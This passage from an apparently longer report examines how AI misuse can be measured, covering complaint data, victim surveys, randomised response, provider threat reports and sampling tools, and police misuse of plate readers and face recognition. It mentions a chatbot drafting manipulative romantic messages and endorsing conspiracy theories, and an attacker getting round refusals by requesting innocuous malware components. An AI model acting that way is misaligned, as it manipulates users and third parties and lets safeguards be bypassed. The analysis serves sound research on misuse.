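Even the conclusion that harm rose assumes that AI's share of investment fraud didn't fall. This is reasonable given how much better and cheaper AI has become, but the complaints can't confirm it. If 10% of the 2024 investment fraud complaints had involved AI, that would have been about 4,800 complaints, more than the 4,356 the FBI labelled as involving AI in 2025.

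The AI Incident Database is no better a guide, because some entries describe many victims at once. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, and they estimate that the 2025 entries describe between 23 and 970,166 people.

### People depicted in sexual deepfakes

Mengesha and colleagues think non-consensual sexual deepfakes are common enough that population surveys measure them better than incident reports do. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a study published in 2024, and 2.2% said they had been victims of such deepfakes. The American child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

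These percentages imply far more victims than any count of news stories would suggest. In a country of 50 million people, 2.2% of adults would be several hundred thousand victims. But when so few respondents say yes, careless answers can greatly distort the result. If 1% of the people who had never been depicted ticked the wrong box, a measured 2.2% would correspond to a true figure of about 1.2%. Both surveys also predate the large number of images that Grok posted on X in January 2026, so they don't measure how common the experience is now.

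Undercounts are harder to correct than overcounts, because if the maker never shared an image, the person in it won't know it exists and will answer no. The surveys measure how many people have learned of an image, through a threat, a friend or a public post.

### Victims who do not know

Even people who are losing money may not know that they are victims. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware that they were being scammed. If Gallup had called them that week, most would have said that nobody had deceived them. The FBI was deliberately looking for frauds still in progress, and many of these people would eventually have discovered the fraud when they tried to withdraw their money, so the 78% isn't the share of victims who never find out. A survey at the end of the year would catch some of them, and one a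 year later would catch more.

Covert surveillance has no moment when the victim finds out. A survey of every adult in Evansville would probably not have identified any of the people whose faces the police officer looked up. It might have found residents who wrongly suspected the police of watching them, so its count of victims could have been unrelated to the misuse.

Complaints and surveys are even less able to capture attack planning, because a plan that nobody has carried out has no victim to interview. If the attack happens, survivors can describe it but are unlikely to know whether the attacker consulted a chatbot.

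### Asking the people who misuse AI

The users do know, so researchers can try asking them. In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted to having victimised somebody with synthetic sexual imagery, not far below the 2.2% who reported being victims. Some people will admit to shameful or criminal conduct in an anonymous questionnaire, but many others will lie about it.

*Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, is meant to make honesty safer. In one version, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else must tell the truth. The interviewer never sees the die, so a yes proves nothing about the person who gave it. If a share π of respondents have done the thing in question, then

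share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

Suppose 2,000 people are asked whether they have used AI to make a sexual image of somebody without consent, and 18% say yes. The estimated share who have done so is π = (0.18 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 2%. Only about 9% of those who said yes have done it, which protects respondents because a yes doesn't show that they did.

The protection makes the estimate much less precise. The 95% margin of error here is about 2.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to 4.5%. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of 0.6 points if everyone answered honestly. The die method would need about 34,000 respondents to match that.

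The method also depends on people following the rules. An innocent person who rolls a one may not want to say yes to such a question. If a tenth of those who roll a one say no instead, the share answering yes falls to about 16.3%, and the formula gives an impossible estimate of minus 0.5%.

The *list method* is easier for respondents to understand. Researchers divide people at random into two groups and show the first group four harmless statements, such as "I have used AI to plan a holiday". Each person says how many are true, but not which ones. The second group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second averages 1.93, the difference suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 3% of people.

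The list method is even less precise for rare conduct. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is nearly nine percentage points, three times the estimate. Reducing it to one point would take about 150,000 people. The list also fails to protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because that person's answer reveals that every statement applies to them.

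Both methods work better when the conduct is common and researchers know whom to ask. Suppose a police force let an independent team use the die question to ask 2,000 officers with access to face-recognition software whether they had searched for somebody without a work reason, and 30% said yes. The team would estimate that 20% had done so, with a margin of error of about three points. That would be precise enough to act on, and it would detect misuse that no survey of the public could find. The officers would have to believe their employer couldn't identify them, and those with the most to hide might still say no whatever the die showed.

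Attack planning is much too rare for population surveys to measure. If one adult in 100,000 had asked a chatbot for help with planning a serious attack, a survey of 5,000 people would have about a 5% chance of including even one of them. If one respondent in a thousand said yes as a joke, the same survey would record five false reports.

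## Provider logs and threat reports

When people keep an AI's output private, the provider is often the only outsider with any record of misuse, and it has that record even if nobody admits to planning an attack. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had asked for help with an attack, a rate invented for illustration, OpenAI would have had requests from about 8,000 people on its servers. Finding those requests among the harmless ones would be hard.

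An account's log can include the user's questions, uploaded documents, the model's answers and the times of use. It also includes requests the model refused, which the AI Incident Database's rules usually exclude. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so there may be no log of their use.

Offenders sometimes use chatbots for administrative work too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, whose workers used ChatGPT both to write messages to victims and to manage the office. They had it produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to that victim and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. A survey might reach a few of the victims and a bank might hear from others, but the scammers had pasted their full list into ChatGPT.

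OpenAI could not see the bank transfers, though. The scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. Provider logs are good evidence of what users typed but much weaker evidence of what happened afterwards.

### How an account becomes a published case

A *threat report* is a provider's published description of misuse that it found and stopped. A case appears in one only if something draws attention to a user's account, staff decide that the activity is misuse, and the provider chooses to write about it.

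Software often provides the first flag by scanning conversations for signs of a forbidden use. As with detectors of AI-written web pages, most of its flags can be false when real cases are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 concern a real attack, and its software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. Staff would then have to separate at most 100 real cases from about 10,000 false alarms each day.

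Other investigations begin with a lead from outside. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), scammers sending bulk texts to American phone numbers happened to text an OpenAI investigator. In another, OpenAI used a report from Anthropic exposing an influence operation to link that operation to people OpenAI had banned the year before.

The same report covers three groups of hackers. Two of them overlapped with activity that security companies had already described publicly, and members of the third had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. OpenAI may have started its investigations from those sources, or it may have found the accounts first and looked for matches later. Either way, hackers whose work is already public are easier to recognise, so misuse that leaves no public traces is less likely to pass this stage.

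Staff need the outside information because many of the requests look innocent. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity falls in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating text, modifying code or building a website. The Russian-speaking malware developer in the third group got refusals when asking outright for malicious programs, so the developer asked for components with legitimate uses and apparently assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's behaviour rather than relying on single requests, so it has very little evidence about someone who asks one ambiguous question and leaves.

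If staff conclude that an account is breaking the rules, the company can ban it, pass information to other companies or the authorities, and publish its findings. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing, and October 2025. That figure counts published cases, not offenders, because a network may be one person with several accounts or an office of scammers.

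### A police campaign in the status reports

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the plan was to post hostile comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, and send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. It also included stirring up anger about living costs and American tariffs, and spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

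ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six themes, all except Inner Mongolia. It also named a hashtag the operators had launched, which means "right-wing symbiont".

The investigators could then search for the hashtag, and they found a small number of uses on X, on the Japanese art site Pixiv and on Blogspot. These began in late October and appeared next to memes that matched the themes in the report. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators had probably used another company's model or one of their own.

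Hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November, no video on the one YouTube channel OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. A researcher taking a random sample of posts on X would have been very unlikely to find the campaign, and even one who found a few of its odd cartoons would have had no reason to connect them with the Chinese police. OpenAI made the connection because a user had asked its chatbot to improve the prose of a work report.

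According to the user's other reports, which covered far more than this one campaign, 300 operators were at work in a single province and the police had developed more than 100 tactics against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One unit claimed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

Many of the tactics were meant to stay hidden. The reports described operators filing thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's account restricted, and others posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident about breaking the law. According to a Chinese security official quoted by the user, operators also forged US county court documents and gave them to a social media company to try to get content taken down.

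OpenAI could check some claims against the public internet. The user described spreading a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported such a story in 2023. But OpenAI had nothing to search for in the case of the fake immigration officials. So although the log covered both public and hidden tactics, the part that anyone could confirm was mostly material posted online.

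The unconfirmed part may also be exaggerated. People who write status reports want to impress their superiors, so they might report 300 busy operators when there are only 30 idle ones. The reports match the hashtag, the obituaries and an already known harassment website, which makes the user believable in general but doesn't verify any particular number.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian influence operation in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence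 campaigns* (Huo, 2026) also reports that they used the chatbot to update their bosses.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions fakes that an operation made with ChatGPT, including audio scripts and forged documents made to look like leaks. Some of this material reached the internet, and fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted at least some of the operation's false claims.

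The most elaborate part of the operation involved little AI. The operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented person named Mia Clark. They hired researchers in Latin America, who apparently worked in good faith and did not know their employers were Russian. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would have flagged little in these articles.

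The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they tricked schools in Peru by sending emails in the name of Lima's regional education authority. The emails told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. According to Lautman, the operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them.

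OpenAI found those stories, so the press coverage was real, but it also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. It rated Dark Clark Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. The rating applies to the whole operation and doesn't measure how much damage ChatGPT made possible. OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled those from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier.

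The school emails could well fail the AI Incident Database's test of whether AI made a difference to the harm. One of the most far-reaching operations that any provider has exposed would then not count as an AI incident. If a database accepts it anyway, the entry will describe an operation that AI helped to document more than it helped to carry out.

Operators' use of chatbots had exposed other operations before this one. KPBS (2025) described a network that OpenAI called Sneer Review, whose operators had ChatGPT write a performance review of how they set up and ran the operation. The review closely matched what the network did on social media. In an earlier Chinese case, short posts on X and long Spanish-language articles on Latin American news sites looked unrelated. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters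 the company could not have connected them without seeing how the operators used AI.

Public evidence can also lead investigators to private evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI examined 36 of the articles linked to named experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. If the operators had written their own promotional posts, OpenAI might never have looked at the website.

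### Proposals for surveillance systems

Providers occasionally see government surveillance at the planning stage. OpenAI banned a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said the client was a government. A second user, probably connected with a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

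Other users tried to identify individuals. One asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the answers.

These requests are better evidence of intentions than of surveillance. Neither of the first two users asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built or used the systems. It called its findings a "limited snapshot" and thought the accounts belonged to individuals, with no sign that an institution had adopted ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another user, who wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk warnings. The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and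 managing data but did not explain how to collect it.

The sample is also unusual because it consists of people who got around OpenAI's block on China to discuss sensitive government work on an American company's service. Careful officials would not have done that, nor would anyone whose employer supplied a suitable model. The three proposals show that somebody wanted such systems, but not how many exist.

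### Banned hackers in bulk

Individual cases are weak evidence of how common a kind of misuse is, so data covering many accounts is useful. For its 2026 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyse 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

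*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's own longer analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The OECD's monitor recorded these bans as a single incident. The median is 16 techniques. This agrees with Verizon's analysis but doesn't independently confirm it, because both use Anthropic's bans from almost the same period.

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Victims and security firms mostly see an attack after it has reached them, while a provider can see the months of preparation before that, including for attacks that never take place.

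Anthropic chose the 832 banned accounts because it had enough detail about their activity to match it to the catalogue, so they are not a random sample of all banned accounts. Someone who made only one malicious request would leave little detail, so the typical banned user probably asked about fewer than 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues also don't give the total number of bans or the number of people using Claude, so readers can't calculate a rate.

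Selection also affects the trend. Anthropic scored each account for the risk it posed, and the share scoring medium or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Suppose 134 accounts deserved such a score in each half. If investigators also documented 266 low-risk accounts in the first half, but only 105 in the second because they paid less attention to minor offenders, the share would rise from 33.5% to 56% even though the number of higher-risk accounts stayed the same.

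Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also note that attackers' requests shifted toward work inside networks they had already entered, which is harder to explain by detection alone. Some of the increase is probably real. The specialist hacking tracker, which also uses other sources, shows AI carrying out more of each attack over roughly the same period.

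The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers had set up Claude to carry out many stages of an intrusion by itself. The campaign compromised government targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk.

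### Sampling conversations with Clio

A provider's ban records cover only the accounts it caught. To estimate how common something is, the provider can examine a broad sample of conversations, including those nobody flagged. Reading millions of private chats would be slow and intrusive, so Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which it introduced in 2024.

Clio has a language model summarise each conversation and then groups similar summaries. The model describes each group without names or other identifying details, and staff read these descriptions. Clio also withholds groups with too few users, because a description of three people's conversations could identify one of them.

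In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio in a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will leave users with false beliefs about reality, or lead them to hand their moral judgments to the AI or act against their own values. The harm is mostly to the user, so this isn't misuse, but the study shows what a provider can measure in conversations nobody complained about.

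Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms. It appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 conversations in this sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones.

In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, told them how many hours to wait before sending them, and suggested manipulation tactics, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Users often sent the messages with few or no changes. Sharma and colleagues were concerned about the effect on users, but this could also harm the recipients, who would have had no way of knowing that an AI was helping to manipulate them.

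For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they mostly could not tell what a user did next and measured the potential for harm instead. They did find some conversations in which users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, or acted on conspiracy theories that it had endorsed, but these can't provide a rate of actual harm. Rating errors also matter when severe cases are this rare. If the rating process wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up half of a measured rate of one in 1,000.

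Sharma and colleagues base their evidence on trends on a different set of conversations, those on which users left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in that set, especially after May 2025. They don't claim to know why. The models, people's trust in them, or the mix of users leaving feedback may have changed.

Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that waited for complaints would rarely learn of them, and one that relied on ratings would conclude that they had gone well. A company would have to sample conversations to find them. OpenAI's figures on signs of suicidal thinking among its users also cover people who never complained to anyone.

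Sampling works less well for the rarest misuse. If one conversation in a million concerned planning an attack, a sample of 1.5 million would contain an average of 1.5 such conversations and have a 22% chance of containing none. Clio's protection for small groups would hide any it did contain. Providers need automated flags and human investigators to find attack planning, but these methods don't reliably measure how common it is.

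### Choosing what to disclose

A provider can know about a kind of misuse for years without publishing how often it happens. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them, and it saw people checking for scams millions of times a month. Together, these figures imply that people used ChatGPT to commit scams at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI presented the ratio as good news for scam victims, which it may be, but it gave no total for these uses, and its report describes only a handful of scam networks.

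Companies also have an interest in which misuses they publicise. OpenAI's June 2026 report is about two Chinese influence campaigns. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised American technology policy and had links to accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on its scale, and most of the posts attracted little or no response. The evidence looks sound, with screenshots of the posts and an explanation of how the accounts were connected. But OpenAI probably would not have devoted a report to campaigns this small if they had been about something unrelated to its business, such as bus fares. The number of threat reports on a topic therefore depends a good deal on what worries the provider.

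In the most serious case of this kind, OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 after its abuse-detection systems picked up signs that the user was promoting or planning violence. The company considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police, and the public learned about the ban when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

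OpenAI's threat report from the same month contains seven case studies. Four are about covert influence operations, two about scams, and one about an apparent attempt to trick American officials and policy analysts. None is about a user who seemed to be planning violence. There may be good reasons for that, including the user's privacy and a police investigation. But as a result, readers can't tell from the reports how often OpenAI bans people for apparently planning violence, and the Tumbler Ridge account would very probably have stayed unknown if no attack had followed.

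The available evidence can't settle whether the warning signs were obvious. That depends on how many accounts OpenAI banned for similar conversations, which OpenAI knows but an outsider who has heard about one ban does not. If OpenAI had banned ten accounts and one of those users went on to kill people, telling the police about all ten would have been an easy decision. If it had banned 10,000, most of the reports would have concerned fantasists, novelists and angry teenagers.

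Sometimes a company other than the AI provider discloses the misuse. Fortune (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on information from the security company Gambit Security, that Russian-speaking criminals had used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to hack into a Belgian chemical company and six other firms. A provider that publishes no threat reports can look safer than one that publishes many, so comparing the two by their published cases is unfair to the one that investigated.

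### Other providers and open-weight models

Each provider sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI describes a Russian campaign whose operators had ChatGPT write a news script, split it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator. They then apparently used the prompts in another company's model, which OpenAI could not identify. That company would have seen a series of harmless-looking requests for video clips, without the script that revealed their purpose.

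The same group may therefore appear in two companies' reports, or in neither. An investigation described by Lautman found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reported it under a different name, a simple total would count it twice. If each saw only a few ambiguous requests, both might decide not to ban anyone. Companies can reduce both errors by exchanging information, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's report, but readers with only the published reports often can't match the cases.

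Publishing a threat report also changes how offenders behave. After OpenAI and Meta exposed the Russian campaign with the video scripts in 2024, the campaign's use of AI-generated images fell drastically, according to the French government agency VIGINUM. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that many people take as a sign of AI writing. A threat report can thus make later misuse harder to spot for the provider and anyone who samples published material. Fewer detections in the following year might mean that the offenders stopped, changed their style or went elsewhere.

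Open-weight models are the largest gap in provider logs, because the developer has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy. The Chinese status reports, a rare inside account of such use, described systematic use of AI for monitoring people, profiling targets, translating and creating content, mostly with models that the police ran on their own computers. One monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, though it had earlier caught other Chinese users who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

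If the reports are accurate, the organisation used ChatGPT for office work and did its surveillance and propaganda on other machines. Banning the account may not have slowed the operation much. It did end OpenAI's view of the operation, which was one of the few ways an outsider could have learned what the police did next, since the remaining logs belong to the police.

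## Surveillance misuse in audit logs, court files and leaks

Surveillance is the hardest kind of misuse to count, because the institution that holds the records may also be the one at fault. Search results stay on an officer's screen, and the person under surveillance usually never learns of it. AI companies occasionally see users ask a chatbot to help design a surveillance system, but they don't see searches in a police database.

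The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) describes how the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, tracked a former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, using cameras from Flock Safety, a leading American supplier of number-plate readers. The cameras photograph passing cars, read the plates and store each sighting in a database that police can search. Bakely noticed that he always seemed to know where she had been, and three times she had mechanics check her car for trackers. She learned how he knew only when he told her in a text message, claiming it had been a lapse. According to search logs later obtained through public-records requests, he had looked up her car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times.

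Bakely couldn't get those records while the chief was following her, and she didn't feel safe asking the police force he ran. In August 2025 a judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove continuing abuse. State agents arrested the chief three months later, and he died before trial.

Internal investigators don't always solve the problem either. A Milwaukee internal-affairs detective investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges himself. The criminal complaint alleges he used the same system to watch somebody.

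### How individual cases come to light

The AI Incident Database's *Flock Safety* page includes incident 1697, about a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. New Santa Ana (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Between June and December 2023, he allegedly made 13 improper inquiries in a state police database, including some about his wife and a woman he was having an affair with. He also used Flock to find the woman's car and those of other men she was seeing, so he could follow them. The department put him on leave that December, but he was still able to search Flock the following June, when he wanted her new boyfriend's address. In 2026 he pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours and received three years' probation.

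The exact number of inquiries presumably comes from logs, but the prosecutors don't explain why anybody checked them. The most likely reason is that he also called the woman and her boyfriend as many as 58 times in a day and repeatedly drove past her home. If he had done nothing but look at the camera data, there might never have been a case.

Most known cases seem to have begun with a victim's complaint to the police, typically about stalking in general. The Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, reviewed dozens of stalking cases and found that most came to light this way, while internal investigations had first uncovered only a few. But the firm's list has since grown and now includes at least six cases that internal audits uncovered. In at least five others, a reporter noticed odd patterns in published logs or contacted the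 department.

Audits can find much smaller cases than complaints do. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, charged an officer over more than 10,000 alleged searches for an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit caught an officer after 28 searches. A typical improper search may well be a single lookup of a neighbour's car, which the neighbour would never notice and would hardly stand out in a log.

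The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers. Of these, 46 had allegedly misused Flock's. In 26 of the 50 cases, the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. An investor in Flock called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 officers would be about one user in 3,000.

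The rate of one in 3,000 counts only officers who were caught, and many departments hardly look for misuse. Only about a quarter of the agencies that use Flock have turned on a feature that scans for suspicious searches, such as repeated queries about one car. The police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the feature flagged possible misconduct. At one in 3,000, a department would need 15,000 users to expect five cases, far more than a city of Albany's size could have. Flock publicised the Albany case, so other departments may have found much less misuse, but the true rate is probably well above one in 3,000.

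### A count that grew because people looked

In April 2026 the Institute for Justice knew of at least 14 cases of officers using plate readers to track romantic interests. When Ingraham (2026) published the firm's wider database on 12 August, it held more than 100 incidents of all kinds. By the autumn the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279. (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader.)

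Misuse is very unlikely to have more than doubled in a couple of months. After the Washington Post's investigation appeared on 4 August, local reporters and police departments began checking logs that nobody had read. Some of what they found was old. A sheriff's office in Louisiana fired a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. The chance that misuse would be captured in the database rose sharply, so the database can't show whether misuse was rising too. Its dates are also unreliable. One entry in the firm's stalking list, dated December 2025, describes searches that continued until August 2026.

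General AI databases contain far fewer of these cases. The AI Incident Database's page on Flock has at least ten entries about misuse and several about drivers police stopped because of a false or outdated alert. The OECD's *Flock AI License Plate Readers Misused by Police, Prompting Privacy Reforms* (2026) is a single entry covering stalking by officers across the United States. The first harm it cites to justify the entry is a wrongful traffic stop, which the driver would have noticed immediately.

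### Auditing millions of searches

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used public-records requests to obtain data on more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. In a separate review of searches from June 2024 to October 2025, EFF found that over 80 agencies used stereotyping language about Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

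The hundreds of protest-related searches EFF found are less than 0.01% of the 12 million, but EFF could find only those whose stated reason mentioned a protest or used a related term. An officer who wanted to avoid notice could type "investigation" instead. About 20% of the searches, or around 2.4 million, gave reasons that vague. Most of these may be ordinary police work, but they could also include stalking recorded in the same words.

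Local logs have similar gaps. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained records of 230,000 searches over two years. Officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of them, and one officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anybody noticing. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026) gives "idk" as another example. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% had a link to a criminal case, according to The Washington Post.

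A missing case number doesn't prove misuse, although some tallies come close to treating it as proof. The *Alexandria Times* obtained audit reports and emails that showed at least 56 apparent violations in Alexandria, Virginia. Most involved a missing case number or an inadequate explanation. These broke the department's rules, but the officers may just have been in a hurry.

Lawful uses of plate readers can also look much like abuses. Voice of OC (2026) reports that Costa Mesa uses its 46 cameras to recover stolen cars, catch wanted suspects and find missing people. Police credited Flock as a primary tool in locating the suspect in a mass shooting at Brown University, according to The Marshall Project. Detectives on such a case might search for the same plate dozens of times, including in the middle of the night, and so might an officer stalking an ex-wife. Telling the two apart requires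 information from outside the log, above all whether the officer knows the driver.

Even a precise reason can leave it unclear whether a search was misuse. EFF describes seven searches by the US Border Patrol for a motorist who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles. He had then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing its driver to brake hard. The officer entered "assault on agent" as the reason and cited the relevant law, and prosecutors later charged the man. EFF presents this as the agency targeting a critic, but the logged reason and the charge fit a criminal investigation. In other cases the police were clearly protecting protesters. For example, an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at protests.

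All these audits depend on agencies releasing their logs, and an agency that refuses can't appear in an outside audit. Gathright (2026) reports in *D.C. Won't Say How It's Using Its Flock Cameras* that police in Washington, D.C., have not disclosed who has used their plate-reader data or why.

### How much the AI contributes

A plate reader uses image recognition to turn photographs into text, even when a car is speeding past at night. The tracking depends on AI, even though the officer who later types in a plate number is searching an ordinary database, because Flock's cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month, too many for people to read. The Costa Mesa officer's other source, the state police database, let him look up people and vehicles but wouldn't show him where a car had just been.

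Some searches use AI more directly. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period and to have given a protest as the reason. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, an analysis by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, found searches of camera footage for people, including "yellow backpack" and "person on scooter". These are harder to audit than plate searches because a search for a yellow backpack doesn't reveal whom the user wanted to find, while six hundred searches for one plate point to one victim.

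AI can also cause harm when nobody misuses it. Flock says its cameras capture plates accurately 93% of the time. At 20 billion scans a month, 1.4 billion would be inaccurate, though most presumably never trigger an alert. In Lexington, Kentucky, police arrived with guns drawn at the home of an innocent couple after a camera misidentified their truck. The 279 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database include errors like this, so not all of them are misuse.

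### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches

The best-known harm from police face recognition is wrongful arrest, which is usually a mistake. Officers submit a picture of an unknown suspect, the program returns someone who looks similar, and officers arrest the wrong person. This is misuse only if someone acts in bad faith, but the evidence is as hard for outsiders to obtain as evidence of misuse, because the police hold the search record.

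Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether such arrests were becoming more common in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had documented ten in eight states through 2024. By April 2026, the count in the title of the ACLU page they cite had risen to "more than a dozen". Some of the added cases may be older arrests that only recently became known.

The best figure found for the number of searches was about 60,000, from a US Government Accountability Office report. That count covers seven federal agencies, from various dates in 2018 and 2019 until April 2023. Dividing ten wrongful arrests by 60,000 searches gives a meaningless rate of one per 6,000.

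State and local police made the ten arrests, while federal agencies made the 60,000 searches, so the searches may not have led to any of the arrests. The two figures also cover different years. State and local forces do most of the country's face-recognition policing, and nobody systematically counts their searches.

The right denominator for the risk to a person whom police arrest after a match is the number of such arrests, which is unknown, as is the number of searches. Even a complete count of searches would not give this risk, because many searches produce no useful match and many matches lead to no arrest.

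The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain as well. After a match, police may show the suspect's photograph to a witness, and the arrest report may mention only that the witness picked it out. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it. The ACLU's count therefore covers only cases where someone discovered the program's role and the story reached a court or the press.

As a hypothetical example, suppose state and local police made 20,000 arrests after face matches, and ten were known to be wrongful. That would be a rate of one in 2,000. If the true number were 400, because most files never mentioned the face-matching program, the rate would be one in 50.

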